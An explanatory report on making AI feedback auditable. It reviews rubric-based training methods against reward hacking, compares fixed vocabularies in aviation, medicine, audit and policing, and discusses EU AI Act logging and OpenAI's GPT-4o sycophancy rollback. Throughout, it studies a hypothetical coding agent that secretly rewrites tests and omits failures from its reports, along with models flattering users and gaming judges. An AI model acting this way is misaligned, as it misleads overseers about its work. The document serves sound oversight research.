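The verdicts without a rubric depend partly on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. No doctors compared the answers, and by the doctors' criteria in HealthBench the trained model improved by nearly half. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall than the untrained one. The evidence that the trained model became wordier and less focused is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became worse overall.

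A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### Adding and replacing criteria during training

If a fixed list leaves gaps, a developer can change it as the model learns. In October 2025, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* introduced a method that does this at every training step. A second model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version. It identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria, usually about eight for each prompt. These count towards the reward along with the criteria that people wrote. Developers therefore don't have to predict tricks such as a model praising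 its own advice as the most relevant, which fooled judges in earlier work.

On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 30.0% before training, 46.4% after training with only the fixed, human-written rubrics, and 55.0% after training with the added criteria. After a correction for answer length, the corresponding rates were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. Most of the fixed rubrics' apparent gain on this test may therefore have come from longer answers, while the added criteria still brought a small improvement.

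In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace only criteria that have stopped being useful. Their model writes eight video scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect once the training method subtracts the group's average. A second model replaces up to three such criteria with new ones based on differences between the eight scripts. In one case, every script contained what the user had asked for, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script called its ghost a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained, so it got no marks on the new criterion.

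Models trained with fixed rubrics scored 71.98 out of 100 on average, compared with 73.96 when the new criteria described desirable qualities and 75.80 when they described flaws. This is stronger evidence for the value of criteria about flaws than a correlation would be, though it comes from scripts rather than medical answers. People who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their source preferred the flaw-based version in 38 cases and the fixed-rubric version in 13. But revising a rubric doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods for updating rubrics, and both did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics.

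The replacement rule could remove a safeguard for coding agents. Once all eight attempts leave the existing tests alone, the criterion "leaves existing tests unchanged" becomes eligible for replacement. If it is replaced, an agent that later starts tampering with tests would not be penalized. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still mostly met the old requirements, but their model had little to gain by breaking them, unlike an agent that can't repair the refund function and could change the tests instead. Developers should therefore exempt safety criteria from replacement.

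The method also can't detect tampering if all eight attempts tamper with the tests in the same way. A comparison with an earlier version of the agent might still reveal it, if that version didn't tamper.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria fixed but ignores a random subset of them, typically 30–50%, at each training step. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Dropping criteria at random is meant to make any single trick earn reward less reliably.

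Suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average. One gains all four points on a single criterion, perhaps by using a stock phrase, while the other gains one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped from the score, both answers lead by two points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

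One study used a weaker judge to train models and a stronger one to test them on new questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model in science, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Between steps 400 and 600, the score averaged 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, the largest gain from dropping criteria was 3 points, for a smaller model, and dropping 60% of them was slightly worse than dropping none.

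Randomly dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the science run, stopping near step 200 would have helped more, because the model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%. To know when to stop, the developer would need a stronger judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropping criteria also can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

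### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes looking for missing criteria in advance. One model acts as an attacker and writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, if a rubric's only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

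The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repairs added hardly any criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because they didn't measure how often the trained models exploited the rubrics.

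This method probably has the best chance of the four of catching concealed tampering before it happens. An attacker that has to earn full marks without repairing the refund function could easily try rewriting the test. But the method misses any gap the attacker doesn't try to exploit, and if the judge wrongly marks a good answer as bad, that mistake becomes part of the rubric. Repeating the process for every prompt also takes more work than writing a rubric once.

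### Scores from different lists are hard to compare

A drawback of changing the criteria is that scores from different dates may not be comparable. Suppose an agent meets eight out of ten criteria in March. The developer then replaces two criteria that every agent meets with two that none can meet yet. In June, the same agent scores six out of ten. An auditor who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent had got worse.

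The studies avoid this problem by changing the criteria only in training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the test rubrics stay fixed and contain none of the new criteria. Tian and colleagues test every model on the same 12 measures, and Yang, Guo and colleagues always test with the full rubric. A fixed test has gaps too, but they do less harm if nobody trains on the test or repeatedly uses it to choose between models.

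Frequent revision can also move a rubric away from its purpose. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* of feedback loops when the model and the criteria change in response to each other. For example, if most agents start leaving failed tests out of their reports, new criteria based on those reports might treat the omission as normal. Fan and Yoon guard against this by accepting a revision only if it keeps the original rubric's requirements and improves agreement with a separate set of reference judgements. However, a rule that allows clearer wording but no new requirements also prevents the developer from adding a criterion for a fault that the first rubric missed.

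Keeping some criteria fixed would keep part of the score comparable over time. For the rest, the developer can apply the new list to a sample of old sessions. In the example above, this would show that the March agent also scores six out of ten on the June list, so only the criteria have changed. The developer can do this only if they have kept the sessions as well as the marks.

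## What happened in professions that adopted fixed vocabularies?

Pilots, doctors, auditors, police officers and social media users all report some of what they see in fixed words that somebody else chose. The best evidence on how well this works comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared errors or reports with and without a fixed format. In aviation and policing, most of the evidence is accidents and anecdotes, which can show how a code fails but not how often it succeeds.

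### Aviation: one word for one purpose

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM crew had lined up to take off while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway. A case study by Road Safety Education Victoria describes the radio exchange. The controller read out the KLM aircraft's route and used the word "takeoff", but did not give permission to take off. The first officer repeated the route and added, "we are now at takeoff". The controller replied "OK" and told the crew to stand by. Neither "we are now at takeoff" nor "OK" was a standard phrase. According to Cushing's *Fatal Words*, the crew meant that the plane was lifting off, while the controller thought it was waiting on the runway.

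The official Spanish report, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), nevertheless put the main blame on the KLM captain, who took off without clearance and did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that their plane was still on the runway. But its recommendations, listed in AirlineGeeks' *Remembering the Tenerife Airport Disaster 42 Years Later* (2019), were largely about language. They called for exact compliance with instructions, for standard and unequivocal wording, and for keeping "takeoff" out of route clearances. Aero Corner's *Tenerife 1977* explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standard phrases, then restricted the word to a single context. Controllers now say "takeoff" only to give or cancel permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure". In the terms of the economic models, this permission has its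 own word because misunderstanding it can do so much harm.

Nobody has measured how many accidents this change alone prevented. Over the following decade, airlines also began training junior crew members to challenge a captain, and that training might have prevented the collision at Tenerife regardless of the words the crew used on the radio.

### The word that Avianca 52 did not use

On January 25, 1990, an Avianca flight from Colombia to New York had spent more than an hour circling when the first officer told a controller, "I think we need priority". He said the plane could wait about five more minutes. When asked about Boston, the alternate airport, he said they could no longer get there because "we run out of fuel now".

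Controllers cleared the plane to New York but handled it like any other flight, sending it in a full circle to space out the traffic. Its first landing attempt failed. The captain told the first officer to say that they had an emergency, but the first officer told the tower only that "we're running out of fuel". Another controller proposed a 15-mile detour before the next attempt and asked the first officer if that was fine with him and his fuel. "I guess so," he answered. All four engines then lost power, and the crash killed 73 of the 158 people on board.

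The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), includes testimony from controllers that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency". "Priority" did not require any specific response. The first officer never used the word "emergency", even after two engines had failed. But Avianca's procedures and Boeing's bulletins both used "priority" for low fuel. Boeing had trained Avianca's instructors, and an Avianca captain testified that they came away believing controllers treated "priority" and "emergency" alike. The crew and the controllers had therefore learned different codes, as the Army and the Air Force had over Iraq.

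The NTSB listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing cause of the Avianca 52 crash. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed. In a statement reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he argued that "Mayday" and "emergency" were already standard and that the pilots had failed to use them. Hart was right that these terms existed, but they were little help to a crew whose manuals taught a different term.

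Ordinary language failed here too. "We run out of fuel now" is fairly clear, but the controller who phoned ahead to the next team had not heard that part. Others thought the crew meant that the plane could wait five minutes before it had to leave for Boston, and the NTSB considered this a reasonable interpretation. Once people are required to act on one word, they may treat anything short of it as less urgent. The same could happen in oversight if only the label "concealed tampering" opened an investigation, because reviewers might not follow up on a comment that described the rewritten refund test without using the label.

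The NTSB proposed a glossary of precise terms for pilots and controllers, in which "emergency low fuel" might mean that the plane would run out of fuel in 20 minutes. It also wanted controllers to ask for clarification whenever an unclear message might indicate an emergency. Neither measure would have addressed the crew's poor fuel planning, the wind that disrupted the landing or the overcrowded airspace, all of which contributed to the crash.

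Aviation's fixed vocabulary is still incomplete and still changing. Seiler (2017), in *Linguistics in aviation*, notes that a simple set of phrases could not cover many non-standard situations, so ICAO introduced worldwide requirements for proficiency in English. *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), reports that "affirmative" officially became "affirm" in 2007 and that some recent revisions followed incident investigations. To learn about problems that no phrase covers, the industry relies on written accounts. Pilots and controllers who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, fill in fixed fields, such as the phase of flight, and then describe what happened in their own words. Analysts add the category labels afterwards.

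### Medicine: headings for handing over patients

I-PASS is a format hospital doctors use to hand over patients to another doctor at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Only illness severity has a fixed set of options, and doctors use their own words under the other headings. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists the options as "stable", "watcher" and "unstable". A watcher is a patient who seems stable but whom the staff are worried about. A similar option would have suited the testers who felt that ChatGPT's behaviour was slightly off.

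Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals and compared the six months before with the same months a year later (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
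| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and a handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Harm that better communication could not have prevented barely changed, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat. The small fall in medication errors, the most common type, could have been due to chance.

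The I-PASS study had no comparison group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme was already in use. Two hospitals that began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, about twice the rate of the next highest, account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop, and unusually high rates often fall without any intervention. Error rates did not change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handovers became more complete at all of them. Besides the headings, the programme included a two-hour workshop, role-playing, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much the headings contributed.

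Later evidence is mixed. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) found that reports of harm from bad handovers fell by 47% across 32 hospitals. Those reports came from doctors at the hospitals running the programme, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that provides I-PASS training. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that improvements in handovers lasted for 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.

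*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in which nine of 18 medical teams in Vancouver used a similar set of headings. Those nine teams handed over about a third more patients than the others. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients these teams handed over, compared with 4.1% for the other teams. There were only 20 errors in total, so the trial could not rule out that the headings halved the error rate or more than doubled it. Together, these studies are good evidence that trained doctors leave out less when they have headings to follow, and weaker evidence that patients come to less harm.

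### Medicine: menus for describing scans

Radiology provides a more direct test of a menu. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, Johnson, Chen and colleagues had 34 trainee radiologists report on the same 25 brain scans twice, four months apart. Everyone dictated freely the first time. The second time, 18 of them used software that assembled standard sentences from terms they picked from menus. According to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports than Free Text* (2009), the trainees also watched a video of a senior doctor interpreting the scans. The experiment therefore mainly tested how well they could record findings that someone had already pointed out.

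| Group and score out of 100 | First round (dictation) | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Kept dictating: accuracy | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Kept dictating: completeness | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Switched to menus: accuracy | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Switched to menus: completeness | 68.7 | 54.3 |

Reports written with the menus were slightly less accurate and much less complete, although the researchers had expected them to be better. The trainees complained mainly that the software restricted what they could report and took too long to use. However, AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* notes that Johnson graded all the reports herself, and she could presumably recognise the standard sentences. The study also tested only one program, whose maker has since gone out of business.

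Studies of head and neck ultrasound found the opposite. In *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations*, nine examiners wrote both structured and free-text reports on 43 patients. The structured reports were 94.4% complete, compared with 45.6% for free text, but took 177 seconds to write instead of 107. *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies* reports completeness of 72.4% for structured reports and 20.5% for free text, and accuracy of 77.3% and 12.5%. The last figure is so low that the accuracy score probably penalised missing details as well as wrong ones.

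One likely reason for the difference is that the ultrasound examiners left more out of their free-text reports, so they benefited more from a template's reminders. The trainees who dictated their brain scans already covered about two-thirds of what the graders wanted, so they had less to gain from reminders and more to lose from having to search for the right phrase. The results also depend on how completeness is measured. If graders count the items on the template, templated reports will tend to score higher, and the score won't show whether the template kept out something important that wasn't on the list. Johnson and her colleagues partly avoided this problem by basing their criteria on a survey of 85 clinical staff.

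Readers may prefer structured reports. Health Imaging's *Radiology* describes a study in which doctors rated structured reports 8.25 for clarity and conventional reports 7.45. But a clear report can still omit a finding, and the reader has no way to notice.

### Financial audit: a verdict with a commentary

A company's auditor checks whether its accounts contain serious misstatements. For decades, investors saw little of this work except a standard opinion. An auditor can give a clean opinion, qualify it, reject the accounts or decline to give an opinion, but listed companies nearly always get a clean one, so critics call the system pass-or-fail. If 99 out of 100 companies pass, the verdict carries only 0.08 bits of information on average. The fixed wording makes any departure easy to spot, but the opinion leaves out which parts of the accounts were hard to check and how close the auditor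 came to objecting.

Regulators responded by keeping the verdict and requiring auditors to add a written explanation. In 2013, auditors of large British companies began describing the main risks of misstatement. International standards have required auditors to report "key audit matters" since the end of 2016, and US rules introduced "critical audit matters" for the largest companies in 2019. A critical audit matter is an issue that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor has to explain why it was difficult and how the audit team dealt with it.

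Investors seem to have learned little from these additions. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, found no significant change in how the stock market reacted to the reports. The reason, according to Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, is that companies had already disclosed most of the risks themselves. In the United States, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) also found no market reaction in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, but companies did revise the footnotes that their auditors had singled out.

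A written comment is therefore of little use to readers who already know what is in it. Unlike these auditors, an overseer who has just discovered a rewritten test can tell the developer something new. Share prices are also a narrow measure of usefulness. They show whether investors were surprised, but an inspector might want the text to check how the auditor dealt with a known risk.

### Emergency services: codes that stopped at the county line

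American police forces adopted numeric radio codes in the late 1930s, when they had few channels and needed short messages. Most codes began with "ten", partly because early transmitters took a moment to warm up and often cut off the first syllable. The association of police radio operators published a standard list, but departments changed it. On the standard list, "10-13" was about weather and road conditions, while in New York City it means that an officer needs help.

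Differences between departments' codes do little harm when crews talk only to others in their own department, but they become dangerous in a hurricane or a terrorist attack, when police, fire and ambulance crews from several places share a channel. From 2006, the federal government made preparedness grants conditional on using plain language in incidents that involve more than one agency. Departments could keep their codes for internal work, and many did.

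The argument for the change rests on reasoning and on anecdotes about misunderstandings, with little measurement of response times or errors before and after. The policy fits the economic models, in which separate codes suit groups that rarely work together. But it requires officers to switch vocabularies in an emergency, when they are most likely to fall back on habit.

### Online platforms: complaints without reasons

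Social media companies ask users to report abusive posts by choosing a label from a menu, such as "spam", "harassment" or "hate speech". The menu lets a company sort millions of complaints and send each to the right reviewers. In *What is a flag for?* (2016), Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie argue that the menu also conceals why users object. A user can't indicate how serious the problem is, explain the context or argue that the rule is wrong. Because the company writes the list, every complaint is recorded as a claim that a post broke one of the company's rules.

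Crawford and Gillespie also point out that people flag posts for strategic reasons. Five hundred reports of "hate speech" might come from 500 offended readers or from a campaign to silence an opponent, and the total would be the same. A company can cite the flags when it removes the post, or disregard them when it doesn't, and outsiders can't check either decision. Crawford and Gillespie suggest making the disputes visible, much as Wikipedia's discussion pages preserve arguments over an article. They rely on examples and an analysis of the menus, and did not measure how often users pick a category that misrepresents their objection, or whether comments would help reviewers make better decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to let people who report illegal content explain why they think it is illegal.

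A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has the same weakness, and so does a list of fault labels that only the developer can change. Paid overseers are easier to question than anonymous users, but only if the developer records who gave each label.

### What separates the better codes from the worse ones

| Vocabulary | Situations it covers | Users' training | Way out of the code | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
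| Radio phrases | Mostly routine, with rare emergencies | Extensive, but not always consistent | Plain English | Accident investigations |
| Handover headings | The same questions about different patients | Workshops, practice and feedback | Free text under most headings | Before-and-after studies and a small trial |
| Brain-scan menus | Known types of finding | New software, with a help desk | Too narrow, according to users | Controlled comparison |
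| Audit opinion | The same question every year | Professional qualification | Written audit matters | Stock market studies |
| Police codes | Routine locally, unpredictable in disasters | Only in the local code | Plain language | Mostly anecdotes |
| Abuse menus | New kinds of abuse keep appearing | None | Often none | Examples and analysis |

Stable situations seem to help but are not enough. Brain scans are about as predictable as anything in the table, but the menus made the reports worse. The effect of training is hard to separate from that of the vocabulary, since the programme with the best measured results also trained its users most thoroughly. Avianca's crew was also trained, but to use the wrong word.

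The clearest pattern is that the codes that did better left people room to explain things in their own words. I-PASS mostly fixes the questions and lets doctors answer them freely, while the brain-scan software also fixed the answers. Aviation fixes the wording of a few messages that require immediate action and leaves the explanation of incidents to ordinary prose. Similarly, a feedback form for overseers of a coding agent could require an answer to "Did the agent change any tests?" and provide space to describe the changes. Six cases that differ in so many ways can't prove that this is why some codes did better, but the pattern is consistent with the two hospital experiments that measured errors or omissions most carefully.

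The comparison with AI feedback is weakest on timing and on how systems learn from the feedback. An air traffic controller acts on one message within seconds and can ask the pilot to clarify it. A developer training an AI system combines thousands of labels, often long after the overseers have moved on to other work. One misused word can cause a plane crash, but one wrong label among 50,000 may make no difference unless it concerns a fault that overseers caught only a few times.

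A model in training also changes in response to the vocabulary, whereas the words a crew or a radiologist uses don't change the fuel level or the tumour being reported. Companies under audit and people who post abuse do adapt to the rules, so they are better comparisons for a model that learns to earn high marks. But the studies of audit reports mainly measured what investors learned, and the work on abuse menus didn't measure adaptation either. The professions therefore offer the least guidance on how a model will adapt to the vocabulary, which is the most important problem in training.

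## How can feedback be auditable and still report the unexpected?

Suppose a developer learns in June that its coding agents have been rewriting tests since March, and hires an auditor to find out whether any overseer noticed. The auditor needs four things:

- A complete record of which sessions overseers reviewed, what they saw and what they reported, so that a session without complaints is distinguishable from one that nobody read.
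- Comparable entries, so that a count from March means the same as a count from June.
- The reason for each judgement, with the evidence for it.
- A link from each judgement to what it caused, such as a blocked action, a training update or an investigation.

| What the auditor needs | Preference label | Fault label | Free-text comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Yes, if the form requires one | Yes, if the form requires one | A blank could mean "no fault" or "no time" |
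| Comparable entries | Only for the same pair of answers | Yes, while the definitions stay the same | Only after someone sorts the comments |
| Reason | No | The type of fault, without evidence | Yes, if the overseer gives one |
| Link to consequences | No | No | No |

Labels therefore meet the first two needs well and the third badly. No form of feedback meets the fourth, because an overseer can't know what the developer will do next. The developer's software has to record which training run used each label, or which decision followed it. For a training run, that record shows only that the label was one of thousands used. To learn how a group of labels affected the model, the developer has to retrain it with those labels changed.

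### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record for "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or screen job applicants. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor the systems in use. Under *Article 14*, human overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of the temptation to trust the system too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

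None of these articles requires feedback to take the form of a menu choice or free text. A log could record that an overseer pressed "reject" at 14:02 without giving a reason. Even logs for facial identification, which have the most detailed minimum contents, must identify the people who verified a match but need not include their reasons. The law comes closest to favouring an open channel in the duty to detect unexpected performance, because an overseer can't report an unexpected fault on a form that lists only expected ones.

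The three articles apply to systems in use, so they don't cover the labels overseers give during training, and an ordinary coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system anyway. The six-month minimum would also be too short for some audits, since an auditor who arrived in November could find that the logs from March were gone.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards are late. According to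 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

Lawyers have begun to work out what would count as proof of oversight. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a concern goes next and what happens when the system behaves abnormally, because an organisational chart is not enough. Some duties may be hard to enforce however good the records are. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law makes the companies that provide AI systems mainly responsible for making overseers aware of over-reliance, and does not adequately address design and context as causes. The users of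 Anthropic's coding agent who approved 97% of its requests could all have known about automation bias and still approved requests too quickly.

### How OpenAI overruled its testers

For OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, the labels and the comments conflicted, and somebody had to decide which to believe. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer helped the user or flattered them.

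The favourable scores came from automated tests of ability and behaviour, and from a small user trial that tracked clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The doubts came from experienced model designers who spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet produced a test that a model had to pass before release.

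OpenAI went ahead with the release because trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An auditor could easily have counted the clicks but could not have learned from them why users were pleased. The testers' remarks came closer to a reason but were too vague to act on. OpenAI's account gives neither the number of testers who objected nor their full comments, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have recognised sycophancy from the comments. Asking the testers for examples of answers that felt wrong might have produced a testable claim within a day.

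The case is weak evidence that comments are generally more trustworthy than scores, since it became famous because the testers were right. Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and a company that blocked a release whenever a tester voiced unease might never release anything.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process, which in effect adds that one fault to the fixed vocabulary but doesn't help with others. For faults that nobody has listed, OpenAI made a more important change when it committed to let qualitative signals block a release even when the metrics look good. A developer could make such a commitment auditable by requiring whoever approves a release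 to answer each open objection in writing. The approver could still overrule the testers, but would have to record the reason.

### Recovering reasons from preference labels

If a developer has already collected labels without reasons, some of the reasons can be recovered statistically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derived readable principles from preference labels by prompting language models. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. It works as follows:

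1. Software turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with as few features as possible, learns 32 typical differences between answers. About four of them apply to any given pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers test each description on 300 other pairs and drop those that don't fit.
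4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for differences in length.

The features predicted labels with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. A short list of readable features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

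Some of the preferences would worry an auditor. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Raters for another dataset, HH-RLHF, instead marked answers down for going along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

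Movva and colleagues also measured how the LMArena labels affect reward models trained on them. They trained one model on the original labels and others after reversing up to 1,000 labels in which users had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. The reversals raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) and did not significantly change performance on other tests. Auditors need this kind of evidence about the effects of feedback, though this experiment covers a group of labels and a reward model rather than a finished chatbot.

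A recovered pattern can still be misleading. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model trained on the same labels could learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

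Raters had explained some of their choices in writing, so the researchers could compare those explanations with the reasons the method recovered. In 5,000 pairs, an AI judge found that at least one active feature matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that did not apply to the pair. The method is good at finding what a group of raters tends to reward, but much less dependable at explaining why one person chose one answer. It can describe individual raters' preferences only if the developer has recorded who gave each label. With that information, the researchers estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, unlike the majority.

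The method would help little with the rewritten refund test. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions because their representation of meaning was unlikely to capture whether an answer was correct. The method also uses only 32 features per dataset, so it finds common differences rather than rare ones. And if both agents in a pair rewrote the test, the overseer's choice between them would not reveal any objection to the rewriting.

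### Combining a menu with comments

The simplest way to let overseers report an unlisted fault is to add "other" to the menu with a comment box. But if only "other" requires a comment, an overseer in a hurry can save a minute by filing a rewritten test under "wrong answer". Requiring one sentence about every faulty session removes this incentive. Asking for the sentence before showing the menu also helps, because an overseer who has just read a list of five faults may describe the session in the list's terms.

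The developer can also collect only comments and have people or a model assign labels later, which researchers call coding. This suits a new kind of agent whose faults nobody can list yet. But the person or model choosing the label never saw the session, which adds another chance of error.

The comparison with raters' explanations gives a rough idea of how large that error can be. A third of the time, the AI judge matched an explanation to at least one of four features that didn't apply. If each feature was equally likely to match, independently of the others, that is about 10% per feature. Some of those matches were probably legitimate, since a rater can mention something the method missed. A precise fault label should also produce fewer mistakes than a vague feature of style. But even a low error rate distorts the count of a rare fault.

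Suppose a model codes comments on the 1,000 faulty sessions, 30 of which contain concealed tampering that the overseers described. It recognises 90% of those comments and wrongly applies the label to 2% of the others. The result is

0.90 × 30 + 0.02 × 970 = 46 labels,

of which only 27 are right. If the developer has measured both error rates on a checked sample, the true number can be estimated as

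(46.4 − 0.02 × 1,000) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 30.

The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. If only one session in the 1,000 contained tampering, the model would still produce about 21 labels, nearly all of them false.

Coding by a model is therefore better for finding rare faults than for counting them. A person can check 46 short comments in a few minutes and remove the 19 false labels. That still leaves three missed cases among the other 954 comments. Someone would have to read about 600 of those comments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 13 words each, that would take roughly half an hour, while reading 600 full sessions would take weeks.

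Published error rates often cover only false labels. Tang and colleagues estimated that 93% of their reports were supported, but they checked only faults that their pipeline had reported, so the estimate doesn't measure how many it missed. The remaining 7% would be about 1,100 of their 16,118 episodes, a hundred times the 11 episodes in which damage was hard to reverse. Someone therefore has to read each of those 11 before relying on that count.

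In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA proposed a compromise between menus and comments called binary flexible feedback, which allows any question that can be answered yes or no. A model extracts principles from an overseer's comment and records whether the response satisfies each one. From the comment about the refund test, it might extract "leaves existing tests intact: no" and "reports its work accurately: no". A reward model then learns to judge whether a response satisfies a principle written in ordinary language.

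An auditor can check each of these entries against the session, and a new fault can produce a new principle on the day an overseer first describes it. Counting is harder, because one comment may produce "reports its work accurately" and another "does not mislead the user", and someone has to decide whether these are the same principle. A comment that doesn't mention tests also produces no principle about tests, so the developer can't tell from the missing entries how many agents left the tests alone.

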